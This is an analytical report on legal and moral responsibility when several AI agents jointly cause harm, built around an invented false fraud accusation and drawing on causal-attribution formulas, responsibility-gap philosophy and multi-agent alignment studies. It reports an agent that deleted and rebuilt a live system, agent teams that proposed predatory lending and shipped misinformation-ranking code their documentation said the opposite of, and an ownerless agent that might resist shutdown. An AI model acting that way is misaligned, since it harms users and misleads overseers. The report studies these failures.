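Companies can shift these costs among themselves by contract. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover somebody else's loss. The checking company's standard terms might require customers to indemnify it against claims over its agent's work. The checking company would then pay Corvane 60,000 dollars and bill the research firm for the same amount. Corvane never agreed to those terms, so they would not reduce its claim.

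Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would accept much of that result. Burgess holds that whoever accepts an agent's output is responsible for using it, because they were free to refuse it. Users who agree to the provider's terms are also responsible for safe use, except when there are serious bugs.

An operator may have little freedom to refuse a developer's terms. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) argues that operators often carry an unjust share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power than developers. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, which reports on a discussion among people from industry, government and universities, also describes "take it or leave it" terms. Banks do better because regulators hold them directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems, which prompts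 them to negotiate specific terms. Some developers already indemnify customers against copyright and similar claims, and laws on unfair contract terms limit how much risk a company can pass on.

An indemnity protects a company only as far as the company that gave it can pay. It can also undo the incentives that a court creates by dividing responsibility, because a company that has passed on its share has less reason to test its agent. And when an orchestrator picks a new agent in the middle of a task, nobody has time to negotiate an indemnity.

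Interface proposes insurance modelled on British rules for self-driving vehicles. The insurer would compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim would not have to wait while the companies argued about their shares.

### How close each failure came to being decisive

Courts usually settle shares by judgement. Computer scientists and economists have proposed formulas that could make the reasoning more consistent.

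In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern define a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. A factor that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, but if five others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5, and one more switch would have reversed it. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, any voter in the majority could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

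In the Corvane example, the harm requires the checking agent's failure and at least one search error. The checking agent scores 1, because the accusation would not have got out if it had caught the mistake. Search agent A's error made no difference because B made the same one. If B had been right, A's error would have been decisive, so *k* is 1 and A scores 1/2. B scores 1/2 for the same reason.

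These scores rate how close each factor came to being decisive. Several factors can be fully decisive at once, so the scores are not shares of a total. The scores here add up to 2, and those of the six voters in the 6–5 win add up to 6. They are useful to a company deciding which agent to correct first, but a court dividing 90,000 dollars needs numbers that add up to 1.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, provides such numbers. It is the average difference a party makes over all the orders in which the parties could join. In the Corvane example, it is calculated by adding the three failures one at a time, in every possible order, and noting which one brings about the harm each time.

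| Order of failures | Failure that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, checking agent | Checking agent |
| B, A, checking agent | Checking agent |
| A, checking agent, B | Checking agent |
| B, checking agent, A | Checking agent |
| Checking agent, A, B | A |
| Checking agent, B, A | B |

The checking agent's failure completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. A and B each complete it in one order, so each has a share of 1/6. The checking company would pay 60,000 of the 90,000 dollars, and each search company would pay 15,000.

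With more parties, a formula is quicker than a list. For party *i* among *n* parties, take every group *S* that does not include *i*, and add up

|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where |*S*| is the number of parties in the group and *v*(*S*) is the harm that would have occurred if only that group had failed. For search agent A, the only group that matters is the checking agent by itself. Its weight is 1! × 1! / 3!, or 1/6.

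*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) works through a case with the same structure. Three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where more than 75 units are lethal. One firm pours 50 units and the other two pour 30 each, so the fish die only if the first firm and at least one of the others pollute. The usual legal test would make the first firm pay for everything, although its 50 units alone would have killed no fish. Under the Shapley value, the first firm pays 2/3 and the others pay 1/6 each.

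Ferey and Dehez recommend the Shapley value because it is the only rule with these four properties. The shares add up to the whole damage, parties with equal effects pay equal amounts, and a party that makes no difference to any group pays nothing. Dividing two separate harms one by one also gives the same totals as dividing them together. Courts would probably want the first three properties from any rule. Lando and Schweizer add that these shares give parties the right incentives to take care when they all act at the same time.

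Scaling down Chockler and Halpern's scores until they add up to 1 would give shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the checking company would pay 45,000 dollars instead of the 60,000 it would pay under the Shapley value. Chockler and Halpern's measure depends only on the nearest situation in which a factor is decisive, while the Shapley value counts all such situations. The checking agent's failure is decisive if A, B or both were wrong, while A's error is decisive only if the checking agent failed and B was right.

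Agents also fail unpredictably, sometimes even when they take care. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the Shapley value to such cases. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would still have had a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second a 60% chance. The first car's share of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because braking was more likely to work for the first car. Neither car bears the remaining 0.12, because there was a 12% chance of a crash even if both had braked. A court that divided 90,000 dollars this way would still have to decide who bears the remaining 10,800.

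### Knowing what would have happened otherwise

To apply either formula, a court has to know what would have happened without some of the failures. The invented example stipulates this, but in a real case somebody would have to find out whether the drafting agent would have left out the accusation if only one search agent had reported it. They could run the agents again with a corrected note, but language models can give different answers to the same input, so they might need many runs. The work also grows quickly with the number of parties, because three parties can form 7 groups, ten can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million. All this assumes that the handoffs are on record and that somebody can find the errors in them.

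*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which uses Shapley values to train teams of agents, treats the full calculation as intractable. It approximates each agent's credit by removing that agent and measuring how much the team's result changes. This may work well enough for training, but it would give poor results in the Corvane example. Removing either A or B changes nothing because the other still makes the error. The checking agent would therefore receive all the responsibility, just as it would under the legal test that the Shapley value was supposed to improve on.

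Courts also have to decide what to compare the harm with. In an example from Lando and Schweizer, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution, but one emits 15 and the other 25. The harm is the square of total emissions, or 1,600. If the first firm had kept to its limit, the harm would have been 1,225, so its excess caused 375. If the court cannot establish that figure, it might compare the harm with what would have happened if the firm had emitted nothing, and hold it liable for 975. If the court cannot establish that either, it might hold the firm liable for the full 1,600. A court dealing with search agent A would likewise have to choose between comparing the harm with what would have happened with a carefully trained agent and with no agent.

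### Cause and fault

The formulas measure causal contribution, not fault. Suppose the checking company had told its customers that its agent compares a draft with the notes and never opens the sources. The company's causal share would still be 2/3, even though the agent did what the company had promised.

Chockler and Halpern deal with part of this problem by defining *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The expectation can be based on what a party should have known, so a developer could not escape blame by never testing its model. Their definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives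 a person had, and they say that moral judgements need both.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, also consider how hard it would have been to act differently. They imagine 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, and so believes that his own restraint would achieve nothing. Judged individually, the fishermen are almost blameless, although together they emptied the lake. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assign the group more blame the easier it would have been to coordinate, and divide that blame among its members using the Shapley value. On this account, companies whose agents work together would deserve more blame if they could easily have agreed to have their agents pass on qualifiers such as "probably" with every handoff.

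Courts can also adjust the causal shares for fault. Ferey and Dehez do this with weights, and argue that the result matches the American Law Institute's advice to divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Suppose a false report costs Corvane 30,000 dollars, and another company's agent then republishes it, causing a further 60,000 dollars of loss. The first company pays the initial 30,000 alone. With equal weights, the two split the rest, so the first company pays 60,000 in total and the second pays 30,000. If the second company had ignored a correction, a court might give it three-quarters of the weight for the later loss, and each would then pay 45,000. The weights account for fault, but the judge still has to choose them.

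### From agents to companies

Agents cannot pay damages, so somebody has to assign their shares to people or companies, and the result depends on whether this happens before or after the damages are divided. In the original Corvane case, both search agents ran on one developer's model, and the research firm designed the checking step. If each agent counts as a party, the developer pays 30,000 dollars for the two search errors and the firm pays 60,000. If the developer counts as one party, each pays 45,000, because the harm required both the developer's faulty model and the firm's faulty checking.

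If agents are counted separately, a developer can pay less because the firm ran more copies of its model. Had the firm started nine identical search agents and all nine made the same mistake, their combined share would have fallen to 1/10, or 9,000 dollars, even though the model's fault would have been the same. Counting companies instead avoids this. It also makes sense because one correction to the model would have prevented all the search errors.

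The same question arises with the director. If the director counts as a third contributor because their signature was necessary, the director, the firm and the developer would each owe a third of the damages. But if the firm has to pay for its employee's mistakes, its total would rise to 60,000 dollars merely because the calculation lists the director separately. It seems better to count the firm once and deal with the director's blame within the firm.

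That leaves two companies whose failures were both necessary, so the Shapley value can only divide responsibility equally between them. Any other division has to be based on fault, for instance on whether the developer had warned the firm about similar names. If the two companies are jointly liable, Corvane can collect the full 90,000 dollars before the companies settle their shares.

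## The views that nobody fully answers, or that the agent organisation itself should

Dividing the damages settles who pays Corvane Freight, but it does not show that anybody deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that machines will do harm for which no person is fully to blame. If they are right, society can accept that no person is fully responsible and compensate victims in some other way, or it can assign the remaining responsibility to the machines.

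### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns from experience.
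3. For some of the harm such a machine does, therefore, neither its maker nor its user deserves blame.
4. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
5. Nobody deserves blame for that harm.

Matthias explains that the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes what the machine will do, so operators are responsible for the results of using it, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

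A manual cannot fully describe a machine that keeps learning. In one of Matthias's examples, an office tower's lifts learn from the flow of passengers, and one of them leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have removed every such error, because the lifts learn by trial and error.

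Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers had warned the army that it might attack the wrong targets, and the commander sent it out but did not choose the target. Sparrow argues that punishing the robot would make no sense unless it could suffer in a way that people might sympathise with. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be responsible themselves. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons. Matthias, however, thought society could not do without learning machines and wanted morality and law to adapt.

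Unlike the lifts, most language models do not keep learning after release. But nobody can read a model's knowledge as a list of rules, a problem Matthias had already raised about neural networks. Having many agents adds to the difficulty, and Burgess suggests that a chain of responsibility among them may have no unique end. Sparrow also anticipated the Corvane director's position with the example of a fighter pilot who may have the final say on whether to fire but relies on a computer to mark each aircraft as friend or foe.

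### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people answer for the risks they choose to take. A speeding driver cannot predict which pedestrian they will hit, but is still to blame. The research firm likewise took a known risk that its agents would confuse similar names. Matthias considers it irrelevant that, say, 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, because this does not rule out an error by any particular lift. Sparrow accepts the reply for weapons that are merely unpredictable, since a commander who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land off target. The responsibility gap he describes arises only when a machine really chooses its own targets, and he did not think the weapons of 2007 did.

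Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that human choices lie behind everything a system "decides". In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a fault in a tool that tracks customers' cloud costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent. But by their own account, someone had made a mistake earlier, since Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes did not cover agents.

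*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that a machine can bear no responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate it. This assumes there is always a fixed amount of responsibility to assign. If those people took every reasonable precaution, the machine's inability to deserve blame does not make them blameworthy.

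Champagne and Tonkens offer a second reply in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, which they call a "blank check". This answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the person agreed to the arrangement. It suits a general or a chief executive, who can refuse, better than an employee who has to sign 40 reports a day. It also gives victims somebody who owes them an explanation, although agreeing to answer for a wrong is different from committing it.

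The third reply is that victims can receive compensation even if nobody is to blame, as they do under strict liability. Matthias himself mentions that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think existing institutions can cope with whatever uncertainty remains "deflationists". They are probably right about compensation. Corvane would also want the firm to withdraw the accusation, but the firm can do that without being to blame.

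Experiments suggest that ordinary people readily blame humans. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a human and an AI both intended harm, participants considered the human more of a cause, even if the human was further removed from the outcome. The paper treats this as evidence against the gap. But people can be wrong about who is responsible, and this finding concerns intended harm, which nobody at the research firm intended.

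The argument survives these replies only in a narrow form. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) borrows a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which there is a responsibility gap if nobody is fully responsible for what a machine did, but a human who had done the same thing would have been. Such a gap requires everybody involved to have been careful, and in both the Corvane case and the Kiro outage somebody was careless.

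### When a group's judgment differs from its members'

Philosophers had already found a similar shortfall of responsibility in human organisations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that the company itself should have been held responsible, in addition to the people in it.

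His reason is that an organisation can reach a judgment that none of its members holds. Suppose the research firm has three reviewing agents vote on whether a report may accuse Corvane of fraud. The accusation is justified only if the court judgment still stands, found fraud, and concerns Corvane Freight.

| | Judgment stands? | Found fraud? | Concerns Corvane Freight? | Accuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
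| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts all three conditions while rejecting the conclusion that follows from them. If the orchestrator counts the votes on the conditions and draws the conclusion itself, the report will accuse Corvane although every reviewer opposed the accusation. If the orchestrator counts only the votes in the last column, the report will leave out the accusation, but the organisation cannot give a reason for the omission, because a majority rejected each possible objection.

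Christian List's example is a three-judge court deciding a contract dispute. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), he and Philip Pettit discuss their proof that the problem is general. No voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions if it allows every consistent combination of individual views, counts all members equally and treats all questions alike. To be consistent, a group must give up one of these conditions, for instance by letting its answers to some questions determine its answers to others.

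List concludes that a group's responsibility does not always reduce to that of its members. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* objects that the puzzle is about how institutions are designed and does not show that groups have minds. The objection seems strong for the three reviewers. A few lines of code could count their votes, and nobody would say the code had a belief about Corvane. Whoever chose the counting rule could also have worked out what results it might produce. List accepts that people who design an organisation share responsibility for its actions, but sees no reason why the individual shares must always add up to the whole.

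Groups of agents behave differently from single ones. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 12 tasks that set business goals against safety guidelines. That is a good reason to test the whole group before using it, but it does not show that the group can be responsible.

### Does an agent organisation qualify?

List defines an intentional agent as anything that represents the world, has goals, and acts on both. Even a thermostat can qualify. The Corvane organisation also qualifies, since its notes describe suppliers, its goal is a finished report, and it acts by searching and writing. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect AI agents to form group agents much as people form companies. In their example, agents with different skills produce a financial report that none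 of them could have produced alone.

For an entity to be responsible, List also requires that it can judge right and wrong and act on that judgment, has access to the information it needs, and controls its choice. He thinks well-organised companies meet these conditions because they have procedures, such as ethics committees, for deciding what they may do, and because outsiders can challenge them and get reasons in reply.

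The Corvane organisation had access to the information, since it could have read the court judgment. It had some control, because the drafting agent could have left the accusation out, although the firm had decided what each agent would check. It is harder to say whether the organisation could make moral judgments. Language models can discuss whether it is wrong to publish an unconfirmed accusation, and sometimes refuse to write one. *Agency and Architectural Limits* denies that systems built on optimisation can respond to moral norms at all, while List sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware should prevent a system from doing so.

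The organisation as a whole is easier to assess, because no step in its work required any agent to consider whether the report was fair to Corvane. It therefore had no procedure for making the judgment that List demands. A firm could add such a step, but that alone would not prove that the organisation understood what it owed to anyone.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it meets his conditions or if legal representatives take full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that the first option could keep a medical system off the market even if it made fewer mistakes than doctors, and that the second would make people liable for harm that, by assumption, was not fully their fault. It argues that regulators should instead monitor how well such systems perform, which they can do without deciding whether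 a machine is a moral agent.

### Three legal proposals

Legislatures could give agents a legal status without settling whether agents can deserve blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An agent could then be sued without having the right to vote.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes placing legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Agents would have to refuse illegal orders, and developers would design them to do so. An agent without property could not pay a victim anything, but the duties might make it easier to sue the company that uses the agent, because vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by an employee. If the agent has no duties, the company can argue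 that the agent did nothing legally wrong and that the company is therefore not liable.

A referee whom List quotes suggests a way around that argument. Negligence law compares conduct with an external standard, so an agent could fall below the standard without understanding morality, and whoever deployed it would pay. Corvane could then compare the agents' research with that of a careful human researcher, without having to find out which employee had made a mistake.

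*Full legal personality* would let an agent organisation own money, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owner does not appear. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or stop its software. Their main concern is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. With legal personality, a victim of such an agent could sue it, but could collect only what it owned.

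Legislatures have mostly moved against legal personhood for AI. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for "making good any damage they may cause", but in 2020 Parliament declared that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying AI personhood.

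The third proposal is *compulsory insurance or a compensation fund*. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would pay injured patients without making anyone liable for harm that wasn't their fault. An insurer normally has to know whose policy covers the harm, but a fund financed by a levy on the whole industry could pay even when nobody can find the operator. British motor insurers finance a similar body, which compensates the victims of untraced drivers.

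A fund is the most useful of the three for a victim who mainly needs money. But it does not explain or correct a false report, and it might not cover a lost contract. If every company pays the same levy, careful companies subsidise careless ones. Charging more to companies with a record of claims would reduce that problem.

### The comparison with limited companies

Supporters of legal personality for agents often point out that companies are legal persons despite having no feelings or bodies. Critics raise three difficulties, and the comparison only partly resolves each one.

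An agent organisation owns nothing it could use to pay damages, and it doesn't fear punishment. The law could require it to hold capital or insurance before it starts work, as List suggests, but deterring it is harder. A company feels no fear either, but the people inside it try to avoid fines because shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs. If an agent organisation pays a fine out of its owner's capital, the fine deters the owner. An agent with no owner would respond to the threat of a fine only if its training or instructions led it to protect its funds, and that might make it harder to shut down.

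The agent organisation's identity is also short-lived. The sub-agents that researched Corvane stopped running when the task ended, and the next report may come from new copies of an updated model. Leibo and colleagues reply that an agent could have a stable address, such as an entry in a public register or a cryptographic identifier. A company can replace its entire staff and remain the same company. But in the agents' case, a registration and a bank account are what would persist, and the research firm can already obtain both by setting up a subsidiary to run its agents.

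The most serious difficulty is that owners could use the new legal person to avoid liability. If the research firm registered its agent organisation separately and gave it 5,000 dollars, Corvane could win a judgment for 90,000 dollars against the organisation and collect only 5,000. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the claim would have been true if the chatbot had had legal personhood. The roboticist Noel Sharkey accused manufacturers of seeking personhood for robots to escape responsibility for them.

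List answers that company law does not excuse directors and employees from their own wrongs, and that the people behind an agent would likewise stay responsible for what they did. That is correct, but shareholders in a limited company usually lose no more than they invested. Someone falsely accused by a human company can often sue the employee who wrote the accusation as well as the company, but in an agent organisation software has replaced that employee.

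A legislature could close this loophole by making owners pay whatever the agent organisation cannot. Victims would then still depend on the owners, and the agent organisation's legal personality would add little.

### What these views say about Corvane Freight

The invented case contains no responsibility gap, because the director, the firm and the developer could each have prevented the accusation. There might be a gap if all three had taken every reasonable precaution and the agent that formats finished reports had then added an accusation of fraud, which no agent had done in a million test runs. A human employee who did this would be to blame, but perhaps nobody is to blame when an agent does it. But a critic could ask why the firm let an agent alter a report after the director had signed it. Even if the firm had a good reason, Corvane should receive compensation, through strict liability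 or a fund, and the firm should withdraw the accusation.

The research firm is a suitable candidate for those who want the organisation itself to be responsible. It is a group agent in List's sense, with money, a registered name and people who can reply to a complaint. The agents it runs have none of these, so making them a separate legal person would give Corvane a defendant that could pay nothing, either alongside the firm or in its place.

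Legal personality would help more if the report had come from agents with no identifiable owner. Corvane could then ask a court to seize the account that pays for their servers. The money might not cover Corvane's loss, but the seizure could stop the agents from publishing the accusation again.

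## Whether a fault can be traced to one agent or lies in the arrangement of agents

The developer and the research firm can each blame the other for the accusation against Corvane Freight. Which has the better case depends partly on whether the search agents' model confuses similar names wherever it runs, or did so only because of how the firm had arranged its agents. The arrangement covers which agent does what, what instructions and material each one receives, and which agent checks the result.

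A fault in the model suggests that the developer is responsible, while a fault in the arrangement suggests that whoever designed it is. That is often the operator, but Anthropic designed the arrangement behind Claude's Research feature, and some firms buy a ready-made one from a software vendor. If nobody can tell which kind of fault occurred, dividing responsibility by contribution becomes guesswork, because calculating the shares requires knowing what would have happened without each failure. The operator view depends least on this distinction, since the firm must answer to Corvane either way. But the firm still needs to know what to repair and whether it can recover any money from the developer.

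### The same model alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with agent organisations on the same 12 tasks, designed to bring business goals into tension with safety guidelines. Because both ran on the same model, any difference in the results had to come from the arrangement.

Ten of the tasks went to an AI consultancy. Its agents emailed one another and had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web search intern. One agent, the communication director, wrote the final proposal. Shen and colleagues based each task on a case in which a US federal agency had punished a company. In one task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that poorer households and some minority communities bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent. A real lender,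 Countrywide Financial, paid $335 million to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers more.

The other two tasks went to an AI software team, in which a project manager split the work into tickets and coding agents approved one another's code. One task was to build a system that recommends 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

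Shen and colleagues gave each solution a business score and an ethics score. For the software tasks, they ran the finished code on new data and measured either views and the share of false articles, or cost and the share of missed sepsis cases. For the consultancy tasks, they averaged the grades, from 1 to 7, that seven AI models from different companies gave the proposals. The ethics grade covered eight criteria, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. It therefore measures whether a Claude model follows its developer's rules, which is narrower than whether it behaves ethically.

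With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on the 7-point scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a high ethics grade. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

The bank's request is one example of such a gap. A single agent declined to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested financial education and clearer fees instead. Its response scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation of agents proposed finding customers in postcodes with household incomes below 45,000 dollars, steering them into repeated refinancing, and preparing paperwork to defend the plan against regulators. Its response scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

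AI graders might have preferred cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The AI graders had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so people saw a somewhat smaller gap. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an expert in ethics.

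### Split tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two mechanisms behind the gap.

The first is that constraints can be lost when a task is split among agents. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that only had to project revenue or search the web did so without raising any. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, whereas the software teams relied on a language model without such safeguards in 37 of 50 runs.

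One of those teams wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, but its code ranked the articles most likely to be false at the top. False articles made up 88% of its recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. Both failed the task, which allowed 5%. According to Shen and colleagues, different agents wrote the documentation and the code, and neither had seen the other's work. This looks more like a mistake than a decision to spread falsehoods, and the researchers accept that poor coordination can cause ethical failures as well as practical ones.

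In the second mechanism, agents notice a problem but often fail to stop it. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own part ignored emails that raised objections, and then stopped writing to the senders. Others added a caveat to a harmful plan without rejecting it. In the software team, reviewers deferred to the agents whose work they were checking. One coding agent asked for approval of a plan that would maximise misinformation, and the reviewing agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Shen and colleagues compare this to diffusion of responsibility among people.

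As Shen and colleagues summarise it, the earlier paper *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) traced failures to how people had specified the system, how its agents coordinated and how they verified the result. These causes also lie largely in the arrangement of the agents.

The obvious improvements to the design did not help much, which complicates the apparent case for holding the designer responsible. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some with none, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the structure. They also report that adding reviews alone did not close it. A designer could still give the whole job to one agent, but the result would be less effective.

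### What a newer model changed

Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the same arrangement. The table shows the ethics scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative gap means the organisation scored lower than the single agent.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 | Change in the single agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 |
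| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the gap nearly closed because the organisations improved while the single agents stayed about the same. A developer can therefore remove a fault that appears only when its model works in a group. But the improvement also removed most of the organisations' business advantage, which fell from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy tasks. A few proposals for the car plant and election tasks still had very low ethics scores.

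In the news task, the developer did some good, since a team running on the newer model scored 0.071 higher than a single agent running on the older one. But single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the teams still lost as much as before by splitting the work. A designer might recover that loss by writing the limit on misinformation into every ticket, though Shen and colleagues do not report testing this.

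So neither the developer nor the designer controls the gap alone. An operator whose agents recommend misinformation can't assume the next model will solve the problem, and a developer can't blame every failure of a group of agents on the customer's design.

Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap with two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in a group, so the arrangement cannot explain them. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its organisations less effective than single agents. Grading these models by Anthropic's constitution was also somewhat unfair, because OpenAI had not trained them on it. When Shen and colleagues used criteria from OpenAI's published rules instead, differences appeared in only some of the scenarios, the largest being 1.4 points for the bank.

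The study covers two kinds of work and uses models that are no longer the latest. It shows that a gap can exist and can close, but not how large the gap would be for a firm that sells background reports.

### Programs that locate the fault

Somebody has to read the record of a run to find out what went wrong in one report, because averages over many runs do not show it. The record may contain dozens of long messages. Researchers have built programs to read it and look for the fault, and most of these programs use a language model.

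The program receives the record of a failed run, divided into numbered steps, and usually the correct answer to the task. It has to name the agent responsible and the *decisive step*, at which that agent caused the failure. Human experts have already labelled each run with both. *Agent-level accuracy* is the share of runs in which the program names the same agent as the experts, and *step-level accuracy* is the share in which it names the same step.

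The first benchmark for this task was Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 with 184 failed runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model that read the record of each run in one go named the right agent in 51% to 54% of runs and the right step in about 13%. The task was difficult partly because the records showed what each agent had written but not what it had received. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the runs, nobody could reliably locate the fault from such a record.

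TraceElephant is a benchmark of 220 failed runs whose records include every agent's instructions and the material it saw. The runs come from three systems. One assembles a new team for each task, one has an orchestrator with a fixed set of helpers, and one is a single agent whose components count as separate agents. With the full records, a program investigating the failures identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

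Chen and colleagues also had the program test up to three suspect steps. For each one, it reran the task up to that step, changed the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and checked what happened over the next three steps. This raised step-level accuracy to 33.3% but barely affected agent-level accuracy. They did not run the tasks to the end because, in their experience, "many task failures stem from systemic design issues", so correcting one step might not save the result. Many of these failures may therefore have had no single decisive step.

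The main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the investigator, and current models may do better. But in the system with a fixed orchestrator, the program found the right step in 52% of runs that went wrong late and only 8% of those that went wrong early. Early errors there include splitting the task badly or giving part of it to the wrong agent, and their effects may not show until much later. The program was therefore weakest on the errors that have most to do with how the agents are arranged.

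Accuracy figures can also overstate how well a program locates failures. Failures tend to cluster at certain points in a run, so a program could sometimes be right by guessing a typical position without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures how much better a program does than such a guess.

In *VerifyMAS*, Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order of investigation. Their program starts with a list of possible errors, such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements", and checks whether the whole record supports, contradicts or leaves open each one. It then looks for the agents responsible. The researchers chose this order because some errors show up only when the logs of two or more agents are read together, and programs that examine one agent at a time tend to miss them.

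The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of named faults that were real with the share of real faults that were named. On a benchmark called Aegis-Bench, the method scored 53.6 for naming the agents and 27.3 for naming the types of error when it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored only 7.5 for matching the right agent to the right error, while a smaller model trained for the task scored 12.2. The method also improved error detection on Who&When, but it sometimes lowered the score for naming agents, which fell from 55.6 to 43.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

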